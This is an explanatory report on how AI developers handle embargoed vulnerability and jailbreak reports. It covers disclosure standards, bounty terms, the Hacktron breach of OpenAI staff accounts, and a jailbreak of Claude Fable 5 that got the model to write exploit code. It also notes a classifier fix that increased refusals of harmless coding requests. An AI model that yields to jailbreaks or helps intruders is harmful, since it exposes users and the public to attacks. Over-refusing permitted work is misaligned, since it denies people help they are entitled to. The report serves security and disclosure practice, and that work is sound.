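# How AI developers keep unpatched bug reports and jailbreak reports secret before disclosure

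## What an embargoed report contains and why attackers want it

AI developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, hold reports of flaws that nobody has fixed yet. The flaws may be in the companies' own servers and apps, in their models' safeguards, or in other people's software. Engineers need these reports to fix the flaws, but attackers could use them to exploit the flaws, so the companies keep them secret for a time. Most of the rules for this secrecy come from ordinary software security, where people have argued about it for decades.

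A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker can use to do something the owner did not permit, such as reading another customer's files. *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (Householder, Wassermann and colleagues, 2017) uses the word more broadly, for any conditions that let someone break a system's security policy, so a bad setting counts as well as a bad line of code. A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that makes a model give help its safeguards should refuse, even though the software may be running exactly as its programmers wrote it. A universal jailbreak works across many different forbidden requests.

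A report is a written account of a vulnerability or jailbreak, usually with steps to reproduce it. Many reports include a proof of concept, which is code or input that demonstrates the flaw. An embargo is an agreement to keep the report secret until a set date or event. It is usually part of coordinated disclosure, in which the finder first tells the party able to fix the flaw, and the public learns of it after a fix or a deadline. The PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* explains that publishing the details early gives them to every attacker before users have a fix.

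### One report, field by field

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University passes reports between finders and software vendors. CERT/CC's *Providing Useful Information in a Vulnerability Report* lists what a finder should send: the exact versions affected, how the finder came across the flaw, a proof of concept or reproduction instructions, the impact, any planned publication date and, ideally, a suggested patch. Vendors may delay or reject a report that lacks detail, so finders have good reason to be thorough, but the same detail makes a report more useful to an attacker who steals it.

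In an invented example, a researcher finds a flaw in Foldermill, an open-source library that websites use to open documents their visitors upload. She reports that versions 3.1 to 3.8 are vulnerable and that the fault is in the function that reads embedded fonts. Anyone who can upload a document, with or without an account, can run commands on the server. She lists six steps that reproduce the problem on a fresh installation, attaches a document that triggers it, and proposes a four-line change to the code.

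The range of affected versions makes victims easy for an attacker to find. Websites and products often reveal which version of a component they run, so the attacker only has to check whether that version is in the range. Without the range, the attacker would have to test one release after another.

The bug's location probably saves an attacker more work than anything else in the report. A library can run to hundreds of thousands of lines, and the researcher may have spent weeks narrowing them down to one function. AI developers' records are at least as precise. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* describes entries for bugs found by its model Claude, with the target commit (the exact saved state of the code), location, technical details and reproduction steps.

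The impact section of CERT/CC's *Basic Vulnerability Report Form* includes the question "What does an attacker gain that the attacker didn't have before?" A thief with one stolen report could use the answer to decide whether the flaw is worth exploiting, and a thief with a thousand could use the answers to decide which flaws to exploit first. The PHP Foundation advises maintainers to establish early whether an anonymous stranger can trigger the flaw or only a logged-in administrator, because urgency depends on it. An attacker would use the same information to rank targets.

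Many flaws appear only under particular settings or after actions in a particular order. The six reproduction steps save an attacker who already knows which function is faulty days of failed attempts to trigger the flaw. The attached document saves him from programming an exploit himself. A careful researcher might have made it only write a harmless text file on the server, but the attacker can adapt it because it already works.

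The proposed fix also exposes the flaw, since four changed lines can point to the mistake and show which check was missing. The PHP Foundation warns that even a public commit message naming the kind of bug and the component amounts to disclosure. An attacker who steals the report can also use the planned publication date to work out how long he has, and search the account of how the researcher found the flaw for clues to where similar ones might be.

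A jailbreak report has similar parts to a bug report: the model and version, the kind of request the model should have refused, and the input that got past the refusal. Turning it into an attack takes much less work, because the proof of concept is the input itself, and anyone who has it can send it to the model.

### Who can repair each of the three stocks

The people who can fix a flaw need to know about it, and who those people are differs considerably across the three sets of reports that AI developers hold.

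AI developers fix vulnerabilities in their own systems themselves. Anthropic takes outsiders' reports of these under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*. A company that runs its own servers can usually fix them without telling anyone else, and Householder and colleagues observe that operators who repair cloud services in place often never publish anything. Programs that customers install on their own machines are an exception, because the customers must update them. When the company can make the fix alone, the finder is the main outsider who has to stay quiet. In one version of the terms of its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reports, Anthropic asked finders not to reveal even the existence of a vulnerability until the company gave written permission.

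With jailbreaks, the developer can retrain the model or change the filters around it. These fixes are less definite than a software patch, because there is no single faulty line of code to correct and a safeguard that stops one wording may miss the next. The developer may also be unable to fix the problem alone, since the same input may work on a competitor's model, and the developer can't update models that people have downloaded and run themselves. Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* argues for a process by which model developers tell each other about significant risks and how to mitigate them, with coordinated disclosure in software as the precedent.

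Reports of bugs that AI models find in other people's software are the hardest to keep secret. The company that found the bug can suggest a repair, but a vendor or a maintainer (a person or group responsible for a piece of open-source software) has to accept and release it. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) covers bugs the company discovers in open-source and commercial products, and OpenAI wrote in *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) that it expects such disclosure to become necessary as AI systems grow more capable. Under Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, a human researcher generally confirms each finding before it goes out, and the company includes a candidate patch where it has one. Anthropic also uses outside security firms to check findings and notify maintainers. By the time a maintainer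 opens the report, people at two or three organisations may have read it. Its secrecy then depends partly on how secure the maintainer's inbox is, and the maintainer may be a volunteer.

### From discovery to installation

CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* reduces coordinated vulnerability disclosure to two questions that everyone who knows about the flaw keeps asking: what should I do about this, and who else needs to know what, and when? When someone else needs to know, that nearly always means another copy of the report.

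The first copies are the researcher's own notes and test files. She sends the report by email, through a web form or through a bug bounty platform, and the recipient enters it in a tracker, a database that holds reports and the work on their fixes. The PHP Foundation recommends moving an emailed report into GitHub's private reporting feature, which keeps the discussion and the patch together. This is sensible, but the original email remains as another copy of the report.

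The next step is triage, which means checking whether the report is real, how serious it is and who must fix it. Someone has to run the proof of concept to do this. The PHP Foundation tells maintainers to use a disposable, isolated machine and never their own computers, which hold the keys they use to publish software. Running a malicious proof of concept there could lead to an attack on everyone who installs the package. Householder and colleagues note that if several organisations receive the report, each may need to validate it independently, so each may end up with its own working demonstration.

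The maintainer then writes the fix in a private copy of the project and adds a test that fails on the vulnerable code. GitHub's automated tests do not run in these private copies, so the PHP Foundation has maintainers run the tests locally, which puts the fix on another machine. The private copy disappears around the time of publication, so the guide tells maintainers to save the commits and the outcome of the discussion somewhere permanent first.

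Selected organisations may get details or a fix before the public does, which is called pre-notification. A company that builds Foldermill into its own product, for example, needs time to prepare its own update. CERT/CC's *Maintaining Pre-Disclosure Secrecy* advises giving early notice to the people who write the patch and later notice to those who only pass it on. Service providers are sometimes told early too, if they can put a stopgap in place before the fix exists, but somebody then has to justify telling one provider and not its competitor. OpenSSF's *Guide to implementing a coordinated vulnerability disclosure process for open source projects* treats the embargo list as something a project sets up in advance.

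On release day the maintainer publishes the fixed version and then an advisory, a public notice of who is affected and what to install. The flaw may also receive a CVE identifier, its number in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. The PHP Foundation wants the advisory out within minutes or hours of the fix, because attackers can compare the new release with the old one and work out what changed.

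None of this protects a server whose owner has not installed the update. The PHP Foundation concedes that most people do not update their software components often, and automatic warnings can also be late. Composer, the standard installer for PHP packages, steers users away from vulnerable versions only once an advisory has reached its data sources, and GitHub's review of advisories can lag by days or weeks. Maintainers can avoid that delay by submitting the advisory to a second database. Some equipment takes even longer to patch. Householder and colleagues imagine a doctor whose desktop computer gets its patch long before the MRI machine that produced the scans she is reading.

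The secret parts of a report keep some of their value to attackers after the embargo ends. An attacker who studies the new Foldermill release will find the four changed lines, but the six steps and the working document would still save him time, and many sites will still be running version 3.8. This is why Anthropic generally plans to withhold full technical details for 30 days after a patch is available, for bugs it reports on or after January 1, 2027. The copies in trackers and mailboxes need protecting for at least as long.

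### From full disclosure to written standards

Coordinated disclosure grew out of a disagreement over when to publish security flaws. Supporters of full disclosure wanted finders to publish everything immediately. They argued that a vendor could leave a privately reported flaw unfixed indefinitely, while attackers who had also found it kept using it and users didn't know they were exposed. Opponents replied that publishing before a patch exists helps attackers and leaves users with nothing to install. The usual compromise gives the vendor time to fix the flaw but sets a date after which the finder can publish even if there is no patch. This deadline keeps some of the pressure that full disclosure was meant to put on vendors.

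CERT/CC has coordinated disclosures since its founding in 1988. In an August 2017 guide, Householder and colleagues wrote that most vendors and researchers in traditional computing had come to accept giving the vendor some time before wider publication. They expected internet-connected devices, which are often hard to patch, to revive the debate. They also recalled that CERT/CC caused controversy in 2004 by advising people to use a different browser because of a flaw in the most popular one. When the guide came out, CyberScoop noted that the Justice Department and a process run by the US telecommunications agency had each already produced guidance.

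The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission jointly publish the formal standards under the name ISO/IEC. ISO/IEC 29147, first issued in 2014, covers how a vendor receives reports from outside and publishes advisories. Its current edition is *Information technology — Security techniques — Vulnerability disclosure* (2018), which ISO confirmed in 2024 and now lists as due for revision. ISO/IEC 30111, first issued in 2013, covers how the vendor handles a report internally between those two steps. Its current edition is *Information technology — Security techniques — Vulnerability handling processes* (2019).

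Standard 30111 deals more directly with secrecy. One clause requires any vendor claiming to conform to have an internal policy for handling vulnerabilities, but only recommends that the policy include safeguards against disclosure before a fix. The clause uses "shall" for the policy and "should" for the safeguards, the usual terms in standards for a requirement and a recommendation.

Whether any of this applies to jailbreaks depends on how one reads the definition of a vulnerability. ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2020), the European edition of 29147, keeps the definition as behaviour of a product or service that violates an explicit or implicit security policy. A jailbreak fits if a model's refusal rules count as a security policy, but less easily if they count as something else, such as terms of use.

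### What secrecy costs

An embargo protects users only while everyone inside it keeps quiet. Leaks can be accidental, and CERT/CC gives the examples of an email copied to the wrong person and somebody talking too much at a conference. If each of *n* parties leaks with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. In CERT/CC's example, *p* is one in a thousand, so the chance of a leak is about 1 percent with ten parties, 10 percent with a hundred, and 63 percent with a thousand. Nobody has measured *p*, but real cases can involve that many parties. In the 2021 case of Log4j, a widely used logging library, CERT/CC notified 1,643 vendors. On the same assumptions, an embargo among that many would fail about 81 percent of the time. CERT/CC considers a short embargo more reliable protection than a short list of recipients, since anyone with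 an affected product needs to be on the list.

A tracker also creates a different risk, because a single reader may have access to many reports. If a thousand researchers each keep a report of one unfixed flaw on a laptop, a thief has to rob a thousand people to get them all. Once they have all reported to the same company, he needs only one employee's password, and the reports he gets are already checked, described in a standard form and sorted by severity. The company cannot avoid this risk entirely, because it needs the reports in one place to spot duplicates and decide what to fix first.

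Secrecy also doesn't protect against attackers who find the flaw themselves. Householder and colleagues assume that if one person can find a flaw, others can too, and that not all of them will report it. The value of an embargo therefore depends heavily on how quickly the flaw is fixed, which the developer does not control when the bug is in other people's software. Anthropic had disclosed 5,087 bugs to open-source projects by November 2, 2026, and knew of patches for 629.

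## Reports of security bugs in a developer's own systems

A developer can fix a bug in its own servers or apps without waiting for anyone else, so reports of these bugs should be the easiest to keep secret. But many come from outside researchers, and they often pass through a bug bounty platform before the developer's staff see them.

### Who reads a report on the way to a fix

Anthropic asks anyone who finds a bug in its systems to report it through a form on HackerOne, a bug bounty platform. On May 7, 2026, Anthropic (2026) closed an older disclosure programme on the same platform and directed people with new reports to its bug bounty. It said triage would continue for reports already in the old programme.

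The table below follows a report from there. The middle column comes from the bounty terms Anthropic posted the same day. The right-hand column describes how bounty programmes usually work. The terms don't specify whether Anthropic's programme works this way.

| Stage | Anthropic's stated terms | What normal practice implies |
|---|---|---|
| Submission | The researcher files the report through HackerOne | HackerOne stores a copy, and some of its staff can probably open it |
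| Triage | Anthropic evaluates the report and tells the researcher whether it has confirmed the flaw | Platform staff may make the first check, and somebody runs the proof of concept |
| Repair | Anthropic takes "appropriate steps" to fix the flaw | Engineers who own the code read the report or a summary of it, and colleagues review the fix |
| Outside help | Anthropic may share details with third parties "as needed" | The supplier's staff read them and make their own copies |

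Anthropic pays only for the first report of a bug, so whoever checks for duplicates needs to be able to search all the reports. When Anthropic closes a researcher's report as a duplicate, she learns that someone else found the flaw first, and if her attack still works, she also knows that the company hasn't fixed it.

Anthropic publicly discloses one group of unfixed flaws in the same terms. Its programming tool, Claude Code, shows the user a permission prompt before running certain commands, and Anthropic writes that it is working on a broad fix for ways around that prompt. It warns that it will probably close new reports of this kind as duplicates. The notice saves researchers wasted work, but it would also have shown an attacker reading it in May 2026 where to look for unfixed flaws.

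Anthropic's server logs may hold another partial copy of the report. Researchers must label their test traffic with their HackerOne username, presumably so that the security team can tell it from a real attack. If the logs keep full requests, anyone who can search them for that label can find the requests that demonstrated the flaw, without opening the report.

Anthropic's bounty terms let it share details with third parties only to address vulnerabilities. Anthropic does not name the recipients or promise to tell the researcher who they are. Sharing makes sense when the faulty component belongs to a supplier, who may be the only one able to repair it. The clause appears only in the bounty terms, so a researcher who reads the policy on Anthropic's website and follows its link to HackerOne will not have seen it.

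### What Anthropic asks of researchers and offers them

Anthropic says it fully supports researchers' right to publish and asks them to wait for its written permission only to coordinate the timing. But its own terms set no date after which researchers can publish without that permission, a deadline that usually keeps pressure on a vendor. Any deadline would have to come from HackerOne's general disclosure guidelines, which Anthropic also asks researchers to follow.

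The researcher can still report similar flaws to other companies. If one flaw affects several AI services, Anthropic asks her to send each company a separate report. This is the quickest way to get the flaw fixed everywhere, but it leaves nearly identical reports in several trackers, and a thief could learn about the flaw by breaking into the least secure one.

In return, Anthropic promises not to take legal action over good-faith research, an arrangement known as safe harbour. Anthropic alone decides what counts as good faith, and a researcher who makes threats or demands payment as a condition of disclosure loses the protection. The promise binds only Anthropic, so a supplier could still sue a researcher who attacked the supplier's server to reach Anthropic's systems.

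Anthropic also promises to acknowledge a report within three business days and to keep the researcher's name and contact details private unless she consents or the law requires otherwise. It makes no such promise about the report itself, and neither the bounty terms nor the website policy limits which employees may open a report or sets a date for deleting it. The researcher must not keep any data she collects while testing. Anthropic may well have internal rules on access and deletion, but these documents don't describe them.

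OpenAI runs its bounty programme through Bugcrowd, a rival platform. Researchers do not always wait for OpenAI to fix flaws before publishing them. In November 2025, the security company Tenable published seven weaknesses in ChatGPT when OpenAI had addressed only some of them. Other disclosures came weeks after the fix. According to The Hacker News' *OpenAI* (2026), the security company Check Point published a ChatGPT flaw on March 30, 2026, 38 days after OpenAI had fixed it. Zenity Labs published a flaw in ChatGPT's workplace agents about 46 days after the fix.

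### How Hacktron reached OpenAI staff accounts

In July 2026, three researchers at Hacktron, a small security firm in India, broke into OpenAI employees' accounts and then reported how they had done it, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026).

The researchers got in through OpenAI's public help forum, which runs on Discourse, an open-source forum program. Discourse relied on libheif, a widely used image library, and a flaw in that library let them run their own code on the forum's server. They had first tried to build a working attack with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had struggled over several sessions. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on July 24, and with it they had an attack working against their own test copy of the forum within hours. They then used the attack on OpenAI's forum. TechRadar's *White hat hackers breach OpenAI using Anthropic's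 Claude in under 72 hours*, citing the Wall Street Journal, adds that they had a special version of Claude that Anthropic offers to qualified security practitioners.

After taking control of the help forum, the researchers used a second flaw to get into internal OpenAI accounts on ChatGPT and Codex, the company's coding agent. This flaw was in OpenAI's single sign-on, the system that lets people use one login for several services. The Hacker News reports that several employees were affected, whereas TechRadar describes one hijacked account. Hacktron stressed that the second flaw was OpenAI's and unrelated to Discourse. OpenAI had not publicly described the sign-on flaw by mid-September.

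An employee had connected Codex to OpenAI's private code on GitHub. The researchers told Codex to open a harmless pull request (a proposed code change) in OpenAI's main internal repository. This proved they could reach the repository, and they stopped there. Hacktron says this was less than 72 hours after they first looked at the problem.

Hacktron reported the login flaw through Bugcrowd on July 25, according to 李's article *用魔法打败魔法，OpenAI被Claude“黑了* for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. OpenAI confirmed a fix about 14 hours later. Discourse patched its own software and published an advisory on July 28, rating the flaw's severity 8.8 out of 10. Hacktron disclosed the flaw publicly on September 18, nearly eight weeks after reporting it.

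OpenAI paid $6,500 on September 1. The Hacker News quotes the company saying the award "recognizes the OpenAI-side finding, not the actions against Discourse", because testing the forum was outside the bounty programme. Financial Express' *Researchers use Anthropic’s Claude to find security flaws in OpenAI* calls the exercise an authorised security assessment. That description does not fit the first step, because OpenAI had invited people to test some of its systems but not the forum.

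The bounty was more than twice what Hacktron spent on AI usage for a much larger project. The researchers told TechRadar that they spent two months and under $3,000 using the image flaw against a series of companies, adapting the attack to each within a day or two. They named Slack, Meta and Zoom among the targets, although most of the published detail and vendor confirmation concerns OpenAI. If their account is right, the three researchers' own files held working attacks on several large companies during the work, and no developer's access rules would have protected those copies.

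### What the intruders could have read

The researchers showed that they could control staff accounts and propose a change to OpenAI's internal code through a pull request. 李, citing the Wall Street Journal, writes that they could also read private code. The researchers say they avoided looking at anything sensitive, and Financial Express reports that they stole no source code. The pull request does not show that they could have altered an OpenAI product, since someone would normally have to approve the change first.

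Coverage of the other services is less consistent. CoinGape's *OpenAI Hack* (2026) reports that the researchers reached Outlook and Slack as well as GitHub. According to 李, Hacktron said that a ChatGPT or Codex account *may* connect to Slack, Outlook, Gmail and Google Drive, and that an intruder could inherit whatever access the owner had granted. That describes a risk and is not evidence that anyone opened an employee's mail.

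Nothing in these descriptions suggests that Hacktron reached OpenAI's stored bug reports. How close it came would depend on whose accounts it held. A security team member's account might have exposed dozens of reports, while that of an engineer who had never worked on security might have exposed none. An intruder might also be able to read reports without access to the bug tracker. The engineer writing a fix may discuss the flaw with colleagues on Slack, and a supplier may send its comments by email. The fix is stored in a code repository, often beside a test that triggers the bug. If the engineer asked ChatGPT for help, part of the report may also be in the chat history. An AI account connected to these services could let an intruder search several of them from one place.

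A company can therefore protect its tracker well and still lose the reports through an employee's account. In early 2023 an intruder got into an online forum where OpenAI employees discussed the company's technology and stole details of its designs, according to press reports summarised in ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* (2024). In May 2026 malware spread through TanStack, a set of open-source programming tools, and infected two OpenAI employees' devices. OpenAI told The Hacker News that it had seen unauthorised access to some of the code repositories the two could open, and that the attackers had taken only a limited number of credentials.

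Codex had also been a possible way to reach the code before Hacktron used it. To copy a project from GitHub, Codex logs in with a temporary digital key called a token. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI Codex vulnerability enabled GitHub token theft via command injection, report finds* (2026) describes an earlier flaw, found by researchers at the security company BeyondTrust, that could have exposed those tokens.

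In the TanStack case, the damage depended on what two employees could open. If an intruder stole bug reports, the damage would likewise depend on how many reports each compromised account could open, which access controls determine. It also matters whether anyone would notice the intrusion. Hacktron said it knew of no company except Shopify that had detected its wider campaign, even though it had sent thousands of images and repeatedly crashed the software that processed them. The other companies may have noticed and said nothing. But an intruder reading reports through a real employee's account would leave far fewer signs than Hacktron's campaign did.

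Bounty terms can discourage outsiders from testing this kind of route. Anthropic excludes systems that a supplier runs, even those under an Anthropic web address. OpenAI's help forum was a similar case. Anthropic also forbids attacks on other people's accounts and treats as out of scope account takeovers and compromises involving an insider. A researcher who used Hacktron's route to get into Anthropic's systems would break several of these rules and have to rely on the company's discretion for legal protection.

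The rules exist for good reasons. Anthropic can't give permission to attack a supplier's server, and an account that a researcher takes over may belong to a customer and contain private conversations. But the rules also mean that honest researchers will mostly avoid testing suppliers and staff accounts, which a thief looking for unpatched bug reports could still attack. The developer therefore has to test them itself or hire someone to do it under a separate agreement.

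## Jailbreak reports and their sharing between developers

Once OpenAI had fixed the login flaw that Hacktron reported, the same attack should have failed every time. Developers can seldom fix a jailbreak so completely, which makes it harder to decide when the report can safely become public.

### Why a jailbreak is hard to fix

A model refuses dangerous requests partly because its developer trained it to. The developer can also add classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block the ones that look harmful. To fix a jailbreak, the developer has to collect examples of it and train the model or the classifier to recognise them, hoping it will also recognise versions nobody has written yet. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks.

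In one unusually public case, Amazon researchers found a jailbreak for Claude Fable 5, a model Anthropic released on June 9, 2026. They used it to make the model identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. The US government learned of their report and, on June 12, imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality immediately, so it suspended the model for everyone. The company then trained a new classifier, and access returned on July 1.

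Anthropic reports that, in its own tests, the new classifier blocks the technique from Amazon's report in over 99 percent of cases. That figure covers only one technique, so it doesn't show how well the classifier would handle a version reworked to avoid it. The classifier also blocks harmless coding and debugging requests more often than before. A developer can usually stop more jailbreaks by refusing more ordinary requests, so how thoroughly it fixes a jailbreak depends partly on how many refusals its customers will tolerate.

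Fixing one jailbreak may leave many similar ones. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models, using combinations of simple, public techniques. Both test models for jailbreaks, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that does this for developers and governments. They report that Google considers disclosure programmes a poor fit for jailbreaks because fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. They reply that some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Anthropic's quick work on Fable 5 gives them some support, although that jailbreak was narrow and Anthropic's newest model was offline until the company dealt with it.

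A jailbreak report may also contain dangerous information. A researcher can prove that a server has a bug with a harmless text file. To prove that a jailbreak gets a model to explain how to make a biological weapon, a tester may have to include the explanation, because the developer needs to know whether it was accurate and detailed enough to be dangerous. The explanation is just as dangerous after the developer fixes the jailbreak, so this part of the report may need to stay secret permanently.

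### A jailbreak that is mostly fixed

Suppose a tester finds a jailbreak for an invented model called Brindle. She adds the jailbreak text to 100 questions that Brindle should refuse, and it answers 80 of them. The next day the developer blocks that exact wording, and Brindle answers none. She rewords the jailbreak while keeping the same idea, and Brindle answers 55. The developer then trains a classifier on several hundred variations. Two weeks later, her best new version gets 4 answers, but the share of harmless requests that Brindle wrongly refuses has risen from 1 percent to 2 percent.

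On the second day the developer could truthfully have announced that it had blocked the reported input, although an attacker who understood the idea behind the jailbreak could still get more than half the answers. After two weeks the jailbreak is much less useful, but attackers can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 4 percent chance of working, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts would be 1 − 0.96^*k*, which passes one half at 17 attempts. Real attempts are not independent, and the developer might notice the blocked requests and close the account. Even so, a low success rate per attempt can make a jailbreak look closer to fixed than it is.

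If the embargo ended on the second day, readers could learn the idea and write the version that got 55 answers themselves. The tester and the developer might instead agree to wait until someone who did not build the fix tries new variations and gets fewer than two answers in 100. They would also need a final date for ending the embargo, in case the developer never reached that target.

Suppose the same input gets 60 answers from a rival's model, and nobody has told the rival. Publishing the method once Brindle is fixed would help attackers misuse the rival's model. The tester could first publish that Brindle had a serious jailbreak and how long the repair took. She could hold back the method until the rival has a fix, and never publish the dangerous answers.

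The need for secrecy can also decrease without a fix. Anthropic has drafted a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, from 0 to 4, on which a jailbreak's score depends partly on how much it lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow. In its example, a jailbroken model finding the Log4j flaw in December 2021 would have been serious if no other tool could find it, but the same output would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

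Another part of the scale measures how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public jailbreak gets the highest score, and one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential can get zero. This is a reasonable measure of current risk, but Anthropic also proposes to set the urgency of its response by severity, so a tester who keeps a jailbreak confidential may lower its score and get a slower fix. A leak would then raise the score just when the developer has the least time to respond. Anthropic does allow reviewers to raise the final rating, though, for instance when a jailbreak has no near-term fix.

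### Where testers send jailbreaks

The disclosure terms that Anthropic retired in May 2026 excluded jailbreaks from the main HackerOne form and gave a separate email address for them. Anyone could send a report there, with enough detail for the company to reproduce the problem. Anthropic and OpenAI now also run programmes specifically for jailbreaks, with different rules for different kinds of harm.

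| Programme | Who can take part | Payment | What the tester may reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, biological jailbreaks | Accepted applicants who sign a non-disclosure agreement | Up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak | No jailbreak, even a fixed one, without Anthropic's consent |
| Anthropic, cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Anyone, with no such agreement | None | The findings, after agreeing the timing with Anthropic; other affected developers can hear separately |
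| OpenAI, biological jailbreaks | Vetted testers and accepted applicants who sign a non-disclosure agreement | $25,000 for the first complete success in the GPT-5.5 round | The agreement covers all inputs, answers, findings and communications |

The first row comes from Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026). Participants attack the company's current safeguards through a free version of its latest model, using harmful biological questions that Anthropic gives only to them. They submit reports through HackerOne. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe the terms of the cyber programme, which Anthropic launched after the Fable 5 suspension.

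OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* opened for applications in April 2026. It required testers to find a single input that got answers to all five biology questions from a fresh chat without triggering moderation. OpenAI has since announced that the program will cover only GPT-5.6. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and participants from the previous round do not have to apply again.

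OpenAI also has a public Safety Bug Bounty, but jailbreaks are out of scope. OpenAI refers people who find them to its private campaigns, when one is open (OpenAI, 2026). The public programme accepts attacks in which an outsider plants text that hijacks an AI agent, provided the attack works at least half the time.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that other developers offer less. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. Google relies on feedback buttons in its products, but these give users no place to describe how a jailbreak works. SpaceXAI gives an email address, which Barton-Cooper used in October 2025 to report a universal jailbreak. He included redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

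Some testers work for the developer by arrangement. For example, FAR.AI tests models for OpenAI before release. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) lists the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private organisations among those that attacked Fable 5's safeguards before launch. Together with Anthropic's staff, they spent thousands of hours on this testing. Anthropic does not give the confidentiality terms these testers accepted.

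Outsiders also can't easily tell who reads the reports. OpenAI says its Safety and Security Bug Bounty teams triage reports to the public programme and may pass reports to each other. Anthropic is creating a team to watch its main jailbreak channels around the clock. Neither company says in these announcements which other employees can open a report.

### What a non-disclosure agreement prevents

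A participant in Anthropic's biological programme may reveal that the programme exists and that she takes part in it, but she needs permission to reveal almost anything else, including the test questions, details of the classifiers and the names of other participants. The rule has no end date, so she still needs permission to discuss a jailbreak after it is fixed. Anthropic may store, share or publish whatever she submits, indefinitely and without further obligation to her.

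A researcher whose Claude jailbreak also works on ChatGPT appears to need Anthropic's consent before telling OpenAI. Barton-Cooper and Gleave call the legal position ambiguous under both companies' agreements. For ordinary software bugs, however, Anthropic has asked researchers to report the flaw to every affected company. The cyber jailbreak programme also leaves testers free to report jailbreaks to every affected company.

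Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the looser cyber rules to government pressure over Fable 5, since biological jailbreaks are no less serious. They may be right, but the content of the reports could also explain some of the difference. A leaked answer to one of the biological questions could be dangerous on its own, whereas weaker models could also find the vulnerabilities in the Fable 5 case. This would justify keeping the questions and answers secret, but it is a weaker reason for stopping a tester from telling OpenAI that its model has the same problem.

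Strict agreements may also lead to more leaks. A researcher who refuses to sign has no obvious place to send a biological jailbreak, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that many people post their jailbreaks on X instead. They also quote a forum user who was interested in OpenAI's programme but thought the agreement was a lot to ask. Neither company has published how many skilled testers decline to take part, and a few comments are not enough to estimate the number.

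### What the FLARE-AI study found

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws. Four belonged to AI developers (one to Anthropic, one to Google and two to OpenAI). The others belonged to security bodies such as CERT/CC, public AI incident databases, and organisations such as the OECD, whose entry was a proposed framework with no public form. The researchers recorded what each system accepted, how many questions it included and what its operator could do with a report. Between June and August 2025 they also consulted 49 experts at 32 organisations, including nine people at AI developers. Some of the security researchers among the 49 tried early versions of a new form, using them to report real flaws they had found.

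Only three of the 12 reporting systems accepted anonymous reports. The forms ranged from seven fields, on OpenAI's Bugcrowd page, to 53, at the research organisation MITRE. Many asked for little about the model beyond its name, although the developers told the researchers that they also needed to know the version and whether the person had used the website, the programming interface or another company's product. Only CERT/CC and Google asked whether the reporter had already published the flaw or was about to, which a developer needs to know to work out how long it has to respond.

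Nine systems had a route to public disclosure, and eight, including the Anthropic and Google systems and OpenAI's Bugcrowd page, had a process for sharing reports with other organisations. Yet Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers publish reports or share them with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw. Both findings can be true because the researchers counted any system that had a process for sharing reports with an affected party, such as a supplier or a government, whether or not anyone had used the process.

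The finding comes from a survey of public forms and policies, which could easily miss a confidential exchange between two companies. The researchers also examined Anthropic's form in July 2025, almost a year before the company opened its cyber jailbreak programme.

### What companies and governments share privately

Developers share some information privately through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit. Its executive director, Meserole (2026), told a congressional subcommittee that its six member firms are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They signed an agreement in March 2025 to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, including jailbreaks. According to the forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, it had already arranged for researchers at other firms to hear about several jailbreaks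 that Anthropic published. Anthropic's note on reporting vulnerabilities had also mentioned an earlier pilot with other labs.

About a year after the agreement, the Frontier Model Forum announced in its *Progress Update* that members had shared security vulnerabilities and "jailbreak repositories", a term that suggests whole collections as well as single reports. It did not say how many jailbreaks members had shared, how long they typically took to share them after discovery, or how many fixes resulted. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum to publish how much members use the channel, which outsiders currently cannot verify.

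The agreement covered only member firms, which leaves out SpaceXAI and the developer of Kimi K2.7, one of the models that reproduced the Fable 5 results. The Forum plans to try sharing with other leading developers. Without that sharing, a non-member might learn of a jailbreak that works on its model only if the tester reports it to the company directly.

Governments also receive some of this information. After the Fable 5 case, Anthropic promised to notify the relevant US officials of significant jailbreaks and to let them test the safeguards it builds in response. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the change. These arrangements are voluntary and separate from any legal duty to report. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) has argued for keeping information sharing separate from incident reporting, because a system built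 for both may do neither well.

There is less evidence of governments passing jailbreaks to developers. On June 12, Anthropic complained that the order restricting Fable 5 gave no specifics and that officials had provided only verbal evidence of the jailbreak. The company had reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the order. In its two accounts, Anthropic does not explain how Amazon's report reached the government, or whether Amazon sent it to Anthropic first. Both companies belong to the Forum, but Anthropic does not mention any role for it.

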